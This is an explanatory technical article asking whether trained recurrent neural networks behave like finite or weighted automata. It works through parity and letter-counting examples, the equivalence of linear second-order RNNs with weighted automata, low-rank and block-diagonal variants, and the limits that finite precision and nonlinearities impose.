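# Do trained recurrent networks behave like finite or weighted automata, and how can that be tested?

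## What does it mean for a recurrent network to behave like an automaton?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which is all it carries forward from what it has read. An automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but its state is simpler. A finite automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a weighted automaton holds a short vector that each symbol changes by a linear rule. Networks and automata both turn strings into outputs, so a network and an automaton may compute the same function, nearly the same function, or the same function only on short strings.

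The comparison matters because automata are much easier to analyse than recurrent networks. Standard algorithms can determine which states a finite automaton can reach and whether it satisfies a given property on every input. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason for replacing a trained network with an automaton, and adds that an automaton takes less computation to run. Interest in the question has revived with linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba, which now serve as the basis of large language models. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi and Memisevic, 2025) notes that many of these networks fail to learn to track the state of a simple machine over inputs of arbitrary length.

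The question is older than trained networks. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) modelled neurons as all-or-none units and described nets of them in propositional logic. A neuron in such a net fires if, at the previous moment, enough of its excitatory inputs fired and none of its inhibitory inputs did. *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum that led to a 1956 paper, proved that these nets can register, by firing a particular neuron, exactly the properties of their past input that finite automata can register. This theorem answers the question for nets of on-off neurons, but the question remains open for trained networks, because their units take continuous values and nobody designs their transitions. Experiments on trained networks date from about 1989, when Cleeremans,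 Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a small network to predict the next letter in strings from a finite-state grammar.

### Recurrent networks

Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, use a definition broad enough to hold networks and automata together. A recurrent model has an initial state h₀, an update function φ and an output function ψ. On a string x₁x₂…xₖ it computes

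hₜ = φ(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) for each step t, and then the output ψ(hₖ).

When the inputs are symbols from a finite alphabet, the network receives each symbol as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that symbol's position and 0 everywhere else. The types of network differ only in φ and ψ.

In the first-order network, or Elman network (after Jeffrey Elman, who introduced it in 1988), the update is hₜ = g(xₜU + hₜ₋₁V + b), with vectors written as rows. U and V are matrices of trained weights, b is a trained vector, and g is a nonlinear function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, applied to each entry separately. The output function multiplies the hidden state by another matrix and may then apply its own nonlinear function. The input symbol affects the update only by adding xₜU to the sum inside g, so V is the same for every symbol. Elman networks are still in use. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*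 (2026), which is about learning automata that rewrite strings, uses them because the next hidden state depends on the past only through the current hidden state.

Gated networks add gates, learned factors between 0 and 1, to the update. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector beside the first, and its gates set how much of that second vector each step keeps, overwrites and passes on. When an LSTM is compared with an automaton, its hidden state has to include both vectors, since the next step depends on both. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) keeps a single vector and uses gates to blend its old value with a newly computed one.

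A second-order network multiplies the hidden state and the input instead of adding them. Each entry of the new vector is a weighted sum of products, one old hidden-state entry times one input entry. With one-hot inputs, this is equivalent to storing a separate matrix M(σ) for every symbol σ and computing hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁M(xₜ)), where g is a nonlinear function. A second-order update needs more weights than an Elman update; with 100 hidden units and 50 symbols, it has 500,000, compared with about 15,000. Ebrahimi and Memisevic, who call the update "bi-linear", prove that it can simulate any finite-state machine even without g. Li and colleagues prove that a linear second-order network, which has no nonlinear function on its state or its output, is equivalent to a weighted automaton when the inputs are symbols.

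### Finite automata and the parity example

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string from the start state ends in an accepting state, and rejects it otherwise. A regular language is the set of all strings that some DFA accepts.

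Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton can do this with two states, "even", where it starts, and "odd", where it accepts. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 1011, which has three 1s, the automaton moves from even to odd, stays at odd, returns to even and ends at odd, so it accepts. It doesn't need to record how many 1s it has read or where they were. Ebrahimi and Memisevic treat parity as the smallest case of addition modulo m, a family of tasks in which the state is a running sum that wraps around at m.

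We can also write the same machine with vectors and matrices. The state "even" becomes (1, 0) and "odd" becomes (0, 1). The matrix for 0 is the identity, and the matrix for 1 has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two entries. To run the machine, we start with (1, 0) and multiply by one matrix per symbol. The second entry of the final vector is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Any finite automaton can be written this way, with exactly one 1 in each row of each matrix. Okudono and colleagues define finite automata in this form, with true and false in place of 1 and 0.

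### Weighted automata and the letter-counting example

A weighted automaton (WFA, for weighted finite automaton) keeps the vectors and matrices but lets their entries be any real numbers. It has an initial vector α, a square matrix M(σ) for each symbol and a final vector β, and its value on the string σ₁σ₂…σₖ is

f(σ₁σ₂…σₖ) = α · M(σ₁) · M(σ₂) · … · M(σₖ) · β.

A weighted automaton's configuration is the vector it holds after reading a prefix, before the multiplication by β. The positions in this vector are traditionally called "states", which can be confusing because a weighted automaton with two states holds a number at each rather than being in one of them.

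A two-state example counts how often the letter a occurs in a string of a's and b's. The initial vector is (1, 0), the final vector is (0, 1), the matrix for b is the identity, and the matrix for a has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying (1, k) by the matrix for a gives (1, k + 1), so the second entry goes up by one with each a. Run beside the parity automaton, it looks like this:

| Step | Parity reads | Parity configuration | Counter reads | Counter configuration |
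|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (1, 0) | (start) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | a | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | (0, 1) | b | (1, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 0) | a | (1, 2) |
| 4 | 1 | (0, 1) | a | (1, 3) |

The final vector picks out the second entry in both cases: 1 for parity, meaning odd, and 3 for the counter.

Drawing the counter as states joined by arrows makes it easier to see why it counts a's. A weighted automaton computes a string's value by multiplying the weights along each path through its states and adding up the products. In the counter, a path must start at the first state and end at the second, and it can cross only on an a. The string abaa has three a's, so there are three paths, each with weight 1, and its value is 3.

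The two machines have the same size, the same initial and final vectors and the same identity matrix for one of their symbols, but they differ in one matrix. Applying parity's swap twice restores the starting vector, so its configuration takes only two values. Applying the counter's matrix k times gives a matrix with rows (1, k) and (0, 1), which never repeats, so the configuration (1, k) takes infinitely many values although it has only two dimensions. No finite automaton computes this function, even if each state can output a number, because an automaton with n states has at most n different outputs, while the strings of zero to n a's require n + 1. Limiting a machine to finitely many dimensions is therefore a weaker restriction than limiting it to finitely many states, but it still excludes some functions. Li and colleagues give the example of the function that is 1 on strings made of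 some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and 0 on all others, which no weighted automaton computes.

On a real computer, numbers have limited precision, so a network's hidden state can take only finitely many values. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a network with D hidden units, each stored in k bits, is therefore a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. In this literal sense, every network anyone has run is a finite automaton. But two 16-bit units already give about 4.3 billion states, and a hundred give 2^1600, far too many to write down. The useful question is whether the network behaves like a much smaller automaton, or how it behaves as a function on exact real numbers, where the counter has no upper limit.

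### Probabilistic deterministic automata

Many trained networks are language models, meaning that after each prefix they give a probability for every possible next symbol and for the end of the string. The matching automaton is the probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) defines a PDFA as a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function, and a function that assigns each state a probability distribution over the next symbol or the end of the string.

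Parity again gives an example. In the state "even", 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2, and the string cannot end. In the state "odd", 0 and 1 each have probability 1/4, and the string ends with probability 1/2. This automaton generates only strings with an odd number of 1s. The string 10 has probability 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/16, where the factors are the probabilities of a 1 from "even", a 0 from "odd", and then the end.

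Multiplying the next-symbol probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string, and a weighted automaton with the same states can do that multiplication. But not every weighted automaton can be turned back into next-symbol probabilities, because its values need not lie between 0 and 1 or add up to 1 over all strings. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) list two advantages of probabilistic deterministic automata over the weighted automata fitted by the usual linear-algebra method: they are guaranteed to give true probabilities, and they are in only one state at a time.

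### When two prefixes share a state

The standard way to determine how many states a function needs uses only its outputs. For any function f on strings, two prefixes u and u′ are equivalent if f(uw) = f(u′w) for every continuation w, including the empty one. A machine computing f doesn't need to distinguish equivalent prefixes, so each class of them can serve as a state. Reading a symbol σ leads from the class of u to the class of uσ. This transition is well defined because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same symbol is appended to both.

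By the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957, a language is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest finite automaton for the language then has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states. Kleene came close to this idea in 1951, when he remarked that an automaton's state determines only which of finitely many mutually exclusive classes its past input belongs to.

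For parity, the prefixes 11 and 0000 are equivalent, but 1 and 0 are not, since the empty continuation already separates them. Parity has two equivalence classes. For letter counting, prefixes with different numbers of a's are never equivalent, so there are infinitely many classes and no finite automaton can compute the count. But after a prefix with k a's, the value on a continuation w is k plus the number of a's in w. This is a combination of two fixed functions of w, the constant 1 and the count of a's, so two dimensions are enough for a weighted automaton. Equivalently, the Hankel matrix, the table of f(uv) over all prefixes u and suffixes v, has rank 2.

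Exact equality of outputs is usually too strict a test for trained networks. Two prefixes that ought to share a state may lead to next-symbol probabilities of 0.501 and 0.498. Carrasco and colleagues study alternatives. Counting two outputs as the same when they differ by no more than some tolerance can leave several ways to sort prefixes into states, with no reason to prefer one. With a tolerance of 0.15, for example, 0.4 matches 0.5 and 0.5 matches 0.6, but 0.4 does not match 0.6. They instead divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and count two distributions as the same when, for every symbol, the two probabilities fall in the same interval. The classes are then unique, and the Myhill–Nerode construction still works. However, the borders between intervals are somewhat arbitrary. With three intervals, 0.4 and 0.6 count as the same while 0.33 and 0.34 do not.

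### Four claims that sound alike

Saying that a network "behaves like" an automaton can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The strongest claim about behaviour is that the network and the automaton give equal outputs on all strings. For a network that accepts or rejects strings, this requires a rule that turns its numerical outputs into decisions. Cleeremans and colleagues counted a letter as predicted when the activation of its output unit was above 0.3, and a different threshold could have turned the same network into a different recogniser. Because the claim covers infinitely many strings, no finite number of successful tests can prove it unless something else is known about the network, though a single counterexample refutes it.

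A weaker claim is that the outputs are equal on all strings up to some length. For example, a finite automaton that counts a's but stops at 32 has 33 states, each with its number as output. It agrees with a true counter on every string of up to 32 letters, even though the true counter needs infinitely many states. Every function agrees up to length 32 with some finite automaton, because an automaton can keep a separate state for each string of up to that length. With a two-letter alphabet, that takes about 8.6 billion states. Agreement up to a given length is therefore informative only when the automaton is small relative to that length.

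Trained networks do show this gap. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) compares linear recurrent networks with and without a term that adds the input directly to the hidden state. Models with the term fit sequences of 32 symbols but failed on longer ones. Models without it, at the same width and on the same data, followed the automaton correctly up to 512 symbols. The two kinds would have looked equally good in a test that stopped at 32 symbols. The models without the term showed what is usually called length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on strings longer than any in training, but success up to 512 symbols does not show that they follow the automaton at every length.

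Most experiments support a different claim, that the error is small on average when strings come from a chosen distribution. The size of the error then depends on that distribution. The counter that stops at 32 makes no errors on random strings of ten letters, but on random strings of a thousand letters, which contain about 500 a's, it is off by about 468. The distribution also mattered when Cleeremans and colleagues tested their network on 70,000 random strings. The network made no errors, but only 0.3% of the strings, or about 210, were grammatical, so a machine that rejected everything would have been right 99.7% of the time. Two further tests are more convincing. The network accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings, and after training on strings of 3 to 30 letters, it predicted every legal next letter, and no illegal one, in strings of more than 100 letters.

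A small error also doesn't determine the states, even if it is small on every string and not just on average. Carrasco and colleagues construct two language models over a single letter a. The first always gives probability 0.5 to another a and 0.5 to the end. The second gives 0.4 to another a and 0.6 to the end after some prefixes, and 0.6 and 0.4 after the rest. Their next-step probabilities never differ by more than 0.1. The first model needs only one state, but if the prefixes of the 0.4 kind lie at ever-growing distances from each other, the second needs infinitely many, even if prefixes can share a state when the probabilities that follow them differ by up to 0.15.

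The remaining claim is that the network's hidden states are organised in the same way as the automaton's states. A natural way to make this precise is to require a map from hidden states to automaton states that, after any prefix, takes the network's hidden state to the automaton's state. Okudono and colleagues fit a map of this kind from hidden states to the configurations of a weighted automaton, and use it to look for strings on which the network and the automaton disagree. If a network agrees with a minimal finite automaton on all strings, such a map always exists, because two prefixes that lead to the same hidden state have the same future outputs and so belong to the same Myhill–Nerode class and the same automaton state. The claim therefore adds something to equal outputs only if the map must also be simple. For example, the hidden states for one automaton state might have to lie close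 together and away from the others, or be separable from them by a linear function.

A network can produce the same outputs as an automaton even if its hidden states don't match the automaton's states one to one. Consider parity, which is whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s. A network can compute it with one hidden unit that starts at 1, is multiplied by −1 at each 1 and stays the same at each 0. Its hidden state is then 1 for even and −1 for odd, which matches the two states of the parity automaton. Suppose we add a second unit that halves its value at every step and adds the latest symbol, and the output ignores this unit. The outputs are the same on every string, but the hidden state now takes infinitely many values, because it depends on every symbol read so far, with each symbol's contribution halving at every later step.

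In early experiments by Cleeremans and colleagues, a network with only three hidden units had hidden states that fell into groups, one for each node of the grammar, though each group still split according to the path that had led there. Networks with more units than the task required could pass the same acceptance tests without forming clear groups. A companion paper, *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988), also found that hidden states held information about the whole path through the grammar. Researchers who want hidden states that resemble an automaton's may therefore have to train for them. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* describes a training objective that supervises the hidden state at every position, together with a penalty on large weight matrices, in the hope of making the network's dynamics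 close to finite-state.

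## When is a second-order recurrent network exactly a weighted automaton?

A linear second-order recurrent network that reads one-hot symbols is exactly a weighted automaton, and anyone who has the network's weights can write the automaton down. For most other recurrent networks, only experiments can show how closely they agree with an automaton.

### The update and its slices

A second-order network with n hidden units and d input entries keeps its recurrent weights in a three-way table, or tensor, with n × d × n entries. The weight A[i, k, j] sets how much the product of old hidden unit i and input entry k contributes to new hidden unit j. The linear update adds up all these contributions:

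hₜ[j] = Σᵢ Σₖ A[i, k, j] · hₜ₋₁[i] · xₜ[k].

An output vector β then turns the last hidden state h into a number, h · β. The argument below also holds for a network with several outputs, which has a matrix in place of β.

Now let the input be the one-hot vector for a symbol σ. Every term with k ≠ σ is zero, and the update shrinks to

hₜ[j] = Σᵢ A[i, σ, j] · hₜ₋₁[i].

This is the row vector hₜ₋₁ times the symbol's transition matrix M(σ), the n × n slice of the tensor with its middle index fixed at σ.

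Many networks represent symbols by learned vectors instead of one-hot ones. Each symbol still has one fixed matrix, the weighted sum of slices Σₖ x[k] · A[·, k, ·], where x is the symbol's vector. Input-switched affine networks, which are closely related, store each symbol's matrix directly and also add a vector for each symbol.

### The equivalence theorem

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) proved in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that for every weighted automaton with n states, some linear second-order network with n hidden units computes the same value on every string. The converse also holds if the network reads one-hot vectors.

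The proof matches the parts of the two machines. Given an automaton with initial vector α, matrices M(σ) and final vector β, let the network start at h₀ = α, let its tensor have the matrices M(σ) as slices, and let β be its output vector. Given a network, read the same equations in the other direction. It remains to show that after any string σ₁…σₖ the network's hidden state is

hₖ = α · M(σ₁) · … · M(σₖ).

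The formula holds for the empty string because h₀ = α. Each symbol selects its slice, so hₖ₊₁ = hₖ · M(σₖ₊₁). If the formula holds after k symbols, it therefore also holds after k + 1. Multiplying the final state by β gives the automaton's value.

The proof shows that the network and the automaton produce equal outputs, and that the hidden state equals the automaton's configuration after every prefix. Known facts about weighted automata therefore also apply to these networks. For example, the smallest number of hidden units that can compute a function is the rank of its Hankel matrix. Rabusseau and colleagues note that earlier researchers had noticed links between recurrent networks and finite-state machines, but that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated this equivalence explicitly.

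### The letter counter as a network

The automaton that counts a's has two states and two symbols, so its network has two hidden units, two input entries and a tensor of eight weights:

| Contribution | Weight when the input is a | Weight when the input is b |
|---|---|---|
| old unit 1 to new unit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| old unit 1 to new unit 2 | 1 | 0 |
| old unit 2 to new unit 1 | 0 | 0 |
| old unit 2 to new unit 2 | 1 | 1 |

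If we write the input as (x_a, x_b), the updates are

new h[1] = h[1] · (x_a + x_b)
new h[2] = h[1] · x_a + h[2] · (x_a + x_b).

Because the inputs are one-hot, x_a + x_b is always 1, so unit 1 keeps its value and unit 2 grows by h[1] whenever the letter is a. The network has the same initial vector, (1, 0), and output vector, (0, 1), as the automaton, so it goes through the same configurations on every string.

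### Change of basis

Many different sets of weights give the same function. Take any invertible n × n matrix Q and replace

α by αQ, each M(σ) by Q⁻¹M(σ)Q, and β by Q⁻¹β.

In the product for a string, every Q cancels with the adjacent Q⁻¹, so the value stays the same, but the hidden state changes from h to hQ.

The parity automaton shows how different the two versions can look. Its matrix for the symbol 1 swaps the two entries. If Q has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the matrix for 1 becomes diagonal, with entries 1 and −1, and the matrix for 0 is still the identity. The "even" state (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), the "odd" state (0, 1) becomes (1, −1), and the output vector becomes (½, −½). The original network had one unit that was on for even and one that was on for odd, whereas the new network has one unit that never changes and one that flips its sign at each 1. Both networks output 0 for even and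 1 for odd on every string.

An individual weight or unit in a linear second-order network therefore has no fixed meaning. The first version has an "odd" unit and the second does not, though both give the same output for every input. Changing the basis with Q preserves other properties, such as the eigenvalues of each matrix. Parity's swap matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1 in every basis. The letter counter's matrix for a has 1 as its only eigenvalue, and no choice of Q makes it diagonal. Two networks that compute the same function with the fewest possible units differ only by a change of basis, so the function determines these invariants.

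Ebrahimi and Memisevic use the simplest case, in which Q multiplies the whole hidden state by a constant. Repeated multiplication can make the numbers in a linear network grow or shrink without limit. If the update has no additive terms, rescaling the hidden state at any step rescales all later outputs by the same factor, so the largest output stays the largest. They normalise hidden states in this way when they run the trained network, though they did not do so in training.

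### Why linear first-order networks are weaker

Linearity alone does not make a network equivalent to weighted automata. A linear first-order network has the update hₜ = xₜU + hₜ₋₁V + b. After two symbols its output is

f(x₁x₂) = x₂Uβ + x₁UVβ + (h₀V² + bV + b)β.

The first term depends only on the second symbol, the next only on the first symbol, and the last on neither. If we add f(11) and f(00), each symbol occurs once in each position. The same is true of f(01) and f(10). Every linear first-order network must therefore satisfy

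f(11) + f(00) = f(01) + f(10).

Here parity is 1 for a string with an even number of 1s and −1 for a string with an odd number. The parities of 00 and 11 sum to 2, while those of 01 and 10 sum to −2. A linear first-order network must give both pairs the same sum, so no such network of any size computes parity, even on strings of length two. A weighted automaton can compute it with one state, whose value changes sign at each 1.

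Counting a's passes the test, since f(aa) + f(bb) = 2 + 0 = 2 and f(ab) + f(ba) = 1 + 1 = 2. A first-order network can do this with a single unit that adds 1 at each a. A linear first-order network sums one contribution per symbol, which depends only on that symbol and its position, so the effect of one symbol cannot depend on another.

In the other direction, every linear first-order network is a weighted automaton with one extra state. Li and colleagues use the standard device of appending a constant 1 to the vectors. Each symbol then maps the row vector (1, h) to (1, hV + u + b), where u is the symbol's row of U, and this map is linear in (1, h). The letter counter has this form, with the constant 1 as its first entry and the hidden unit of the one-unit counting network as its second.

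Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* that linear first-order networks compute only linear functions of their inputs, however many layers they have. Extra layers do add memory, because each layer can hold inputs for some steps before passing them on. With L layers of n hidden units each, such a network can reproduce an input from up to L(n − 1) steps earlier.

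They also study first-order networks with nonlinear functions between layers but a linear update over time, as in many recent linear recurrent models. They state that a single second-order layer can compute some functions that these networks cannot compute at any fixed depth and width, whatever the nonlinear functions are. However, these networks can compute parity if one of the nonlinear functions is a cosine. A first layer counts the 1s, and the next computes cos(πk), which is 1 for an even count k and −1 for an odd one. The separation therefore depends on which nonlinear functions the network may use.

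Their experiment used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as the function. Each input was a sequence of 20 vectors with five entries, all 1 or −1, and the network had to track the parity of the −1s in each entry separately. With tanh only between layers, networks of one or two layers failed, while networks of four or eight layers came close to zero error with more than 50 hidden units per layer. With tanh in the recurrent update, one layer with fewer than 20 units was enough. A linear second-order network solved the task with five units, one per parity. The success of the deeper networks does not rule out a limit on what they can do with unbounded strings, since all the test sequences had length 20.

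### Continuous inputs and learning from examples

A second-order network can also take input vectors that are not one-hot. Its output is linear in each input vector separately, so its values on strings of symbols determine its value on every sequence of vectors. For example, suppose we are unsure of three letters, which are a with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Given the vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), the letter counter outputs 1.6, the expected number of a's when the letters are independent.

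Rabusseau and colleagues use this linearity to learn a network from examples. Each example consists of a sequence of vectors and its output, and gives one linear equation for the unknown values on strings of symbols. With enough examples, the equations have a unique solution. Spectral learning then factorises the Hankel matrix of these values to build a weighted automaton, which gives the network's weights. The method needs examples of lengths L, 2L and 2L + 1, where L is long enough for the relevant part of the Hankel matrix to reach full rank. It recovers the function exactly with probability one if the inputs are random normal vectors with d entries, the outputs have no noise and there are at least dˡ examples of each length l. For d = 3 and L = 2, this means 9, 81 and 243 examples. For d = 10 and L = 3, the last number is ten million, although variants that exploit the low rank of the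 Hankel matrix can work with fewer examples in practice.

In simulations with random linear second-order networks of five units, the method was trained on sequences of up to five vectors and tested on sequences of length six. Every variant approached the true function as the amount of training data grew, even with noise in the outputs. An LSTM with 20 hidden units performed poorly on this task, though it did well on a simpler one that amounts to a running sum. The method needed more data when the number of states was set too high, and it learned nothing when the number was set too low.

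Li and colleagues later tested a ten-state linear network on hourly wind speeds from a Dutch weather station. After further training by gradient descent, its root-mean-square error for forecasts one hour ahead was 0.519, slightly worse than the 0.496 of ARIMA, a standard statistical model. For forecasts six hours ahead, its error was 1.145, lower than the best competing method's 1.205. These results suggest that the linear model is usable on real data, but they don't show whether other trained networks resemble automata.

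The theorem concerns which functions a network can compute, and training may still fail to find the right weights. Rabusseau and colleagues also trained linear second-order networks by gradient descent from random starting weights, and never got a good model. But Ebrahimi and Memisevic succeeded with gradient descent on discrete tasks in 2025. They trained on sequences of length 2 to 10 and tested at length 500, using addition modulo m, randomly generated finite-state machines and a mixed arithmetic task, with m or the number of machine states between 2 and 50. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the full linear second-order network scored at least 0.99 in every case. An LSTM did as well on small problems but fell to 0.09 on machines with 50 states. The two groups' experiments differ in many ways, including network size (5 units or fewer against 256) and the kind of output, so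 the earlier failures are not evidence against the architecture itself.

The theorem applies to the full networks that Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained, if we take the numerical outputs before the network picks the largest. Each is a weighted automaton with 256 states, which we can read off from its weights. But the parity task requires only two states, and their largest finite-state machine has 50. So the open question for a linear second-order network is whether a much smaller automaton computes the same function.

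### Low-rank and block-diagonal tensors

The full tensor is expensive. With 256 hidden units and 256 input entries, as in those experiments, it has about 16.8 million weights. One way to reduce this number is a CP decomposition, which writes the tensor as a sum of R simple terms, each a product of three vectors. Every transition matrix then has the form

M(σ) = F · D(σ) · G,

where F is an n × R matrix, G is an R × n matrix, and D(σ) is diagonal. The network computes R weighted sums of its hidden state, multiplies each by a factor that depends on the symbol, and mixes the results into a new hidden state. F and G are the same for all symbols. The number of weights falls from n²d to R(2n + d), which is about 197,000 instead of 16.8 million if R is also 256.

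*A Tensor Decomposition Perspective on Second-order RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2024) shows how limiting the rank R affects which functions the network can compute. Raising R never removes any functions, and once R is large enough, the low-rank network can compute every function the full one can. The smaller of nd and n² is always large enough. In a linear network without additive terms, adding hidden units beyond the first R doesn't let the network compute any more functions.

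Parity and letter counting need different values of R, even though both have two-state automata. In both examples, one symbol's matrix is the identity. If R = 2, this makes F and G invertible, so the other symbol's matrix must be diagonalizable. Parity's swap matrix is diagonalizable, so R = 2 is enough, but the counter's matrix for a is not, so counting needs R = 3. No linear network with R = 2 and no additive terms can count letters exactly, however many hidden units it has.

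But such a network can come very close. If we change the lower-right entry of the counter's matrix for the letter a from 1 to 1.001, the matrix can be made diagonal and R = 2 suffices. The output is 32.5 after 32 a's, an error that rounding might hide, but about 1,717 after 1,000 a's.

Lizaire and colleagues also trained low-rank networks to predict characters in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With 1,024 hidden units, a second-order network with R = 4 had only 2% more weights than a first-order network, and it closed 59% of the performance gap between the first-order and full second-order networks. For every total number of weights they tried, some combination of R and hidden size performed better than both the first-order and the full second-order network. But these networks applied tanh at every step, so the equivalence theorem does not cover them.

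Splitting the hidden units into separate blocks, so that each transition matrix is block-diagonal, also reduces the number of parameters. If each block is a single unit, each symbol multiplies each unit by a fixed number. The order of these multiplications doesn't matter, so the network's state depends only on how often each symbol occurred. That is enough to compute parity. Addition modulo 3 doesn't depend on order either, but it needs a unit that returns to its starting value after exactly three multiplications. The only real number whose cube is 1 is 1 itself, which leaves the unit unchanged. A 2 × 2 block can do it by rotating through 120 degrees.

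The results of Ebrahimi and Memisevic at length 500 follow this pattern. Networks with single-unit blocks learned parity but scored 0 on addition modulo 3, while networks with 2 × 2 blocks learned addition for every modulus up to 50. On random finite-state machines, where the order of inputs matters, networks with 2 × 2 blocks failed at three states, with a score of 0.34. Networks with 64-unit blocks learned all machines up to 50 states. The low-rank network learned machines with 25 states but scored 0.01 at 50. Mamba also uses single-unit blocks, but its factors are always positive, which rules out the sign flip that solves parity.

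Additive terms can also do harm. Ebrahimi and Memisevic also trained networks whose 2 × 2 blocks could only rotate. On addition with moduli up to 25, these networks scored 0.98 or more without additive terms and almost 0 with them. Additive terms did not affect the full second-order network. In a more extreme test, they left random single-unit blocks untrained and fitted only the output weights, using two example strings. Without additive terms, the best of several runs was perfect on parity at length 400.

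### What nonlinear functions and extra layers change

The equivalence requires a single layer. Lizaire and colleagues (2026) prove that each additional linear second-order layer allows new functions, because the layers multiply quantities that depend on the same inputs. For example, suppose the first layer has one unit that starts at 1 and doubles at every step, so that it holds 2ᵗ after t symbols. The second layer also has one unit that starts at 1, and it is multiplied at each step by the first layer's current value, so after t symbols it holds 2 to the power t(t + 1)/2. No weighted automaton can compute this function, because a weighted automaton multiplies by one matrix from a fixed finite set at each step, so its values grow at most exponentially with the length of the string.

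The nonlinear function g matters more in practice. Most second-order networks that people train apply one after each step, including those in the 1992 experiments on extracting finite automata. The hidden state is then no longer a product of matrices, so the theorem does not give an automaton for it. A nonlinear function applied only to the output matters less, because the hidden state is still the configuration of a weighted automaton. Many networks use softmax there to turn the outputs into probabilities, which need not be the values of a weighted automaton.

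Adding tanh to the update can stop the network from computing some functions that weighted automata compute, let it compute functions that they can't, or leave the agreement intact. The letter counter is an example of a lost function. Its count can grow without limit, but tanh keeps every hidden unit between −1 and 1, so a linear output is bounded.

The one-unit parity network can still compute parity exactly with tanh. One version multiplies its hidden state by 2 at each 0 and by −2 at each 1, then applies tanh. If the state starts at c ≈ 0.9575, the positive solution of c = tanh(2c), it is always exactly c or −c. Dividing the output by c gives 1 for an even number of 1s and −1 for an odd number, on strings of every length.

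With the original factors 1 and −1, the same network's hidden state still has the right sign, but each application of tanh shrinks it. Starting from 1, its magnitude falls to about 0.12 after 100 symbols and then keeps shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√t. No weighted automaton can produce these values, because on strings that repeat a single symbol, an automaton's value either doesn't approach zero or approaches it at least exponentially fast.

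## Which nonlinear recurrent networks are limited to finitely many states?

Every recurrent network on a real computer is a finite automaton because its precision is limited, but the automaton usually has far too many states to be informative. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) proves that limited-precision Elman networks are finite automata by treating each possible hidden state as a state of the automaton. The same argument works for any network whose next hidden state depends only on the current hidden state and the next symbol.

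The number of states matters for verbatim recall. Fifty 32-bit units hold 1,600 bits, so they cannot distinguish all strings of 1,601 bits, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that linear recurrent networks are weak at recall-heavy tasks for this reason. Counting usually doesn't reach the limit. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a unit that adds 1 for each *a* counts correctly up to 16,777,216, after which adding 1 rounds back to the same number. The unit is strictly a finite automaton with about 16.8 million states, but it behaves like a true counter on strings of ordinary length.

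A more useful assumption fixes the smallest difference between two values that the network can preserve, but doesn't limit how large the values can grow. A unit that stays between −1 and 1 then has finitely many distinguishable values, while a unit without such bounds can count forever. Korsky and Berwick prove that Elman networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, are exactly as powerful as finite automata at finite precision. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, argue that the same networks are more powerful than finite automata at finite precision. These results seem to conflict because Korsky and Berwick allow a fixed number of bits per value, whereas Weiss and colleagues use counters that move in steps of fixed size and have no upper limit.

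### Building an automaton into a sigmoid network

A network with bounded units can run any finite automaton correctly on strings of every length. A sigmoid unit never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so small errors could build up until the network confuses two states. But *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) showed how to prevent this in a second-order network whose units apply the logistic function g(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

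For an automaton with n states and m symbols, their network has n + 1 hidden units, one for each state and one for the output. The unit for the current state should be close to 1 and the other state units close to 0. Every weight is H, −H or 0, where the weight strength H is positive, and every unit has a bias of −H/2, which keeps it low unless another unit raises it. If a symbol leads from state j to a different state i, the weight for that symbol from unit j to unit i is H, which switches unit i on, and the weight from unit j to itself is −H, which switches unit j off. The weight from unit j to the output unit is H if state i accepts and −H if it rejects. The network therefore needs at most 3mn nonzero weights.

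For parity, the updates on the symbol 1 are

new even = g(H · odd − H · even − H/2)
new odd = g(H · even − H · odd − H/2).

On the symbol 0, each state unit depends only on its own old value x:

new x = g(Hx − H/2).

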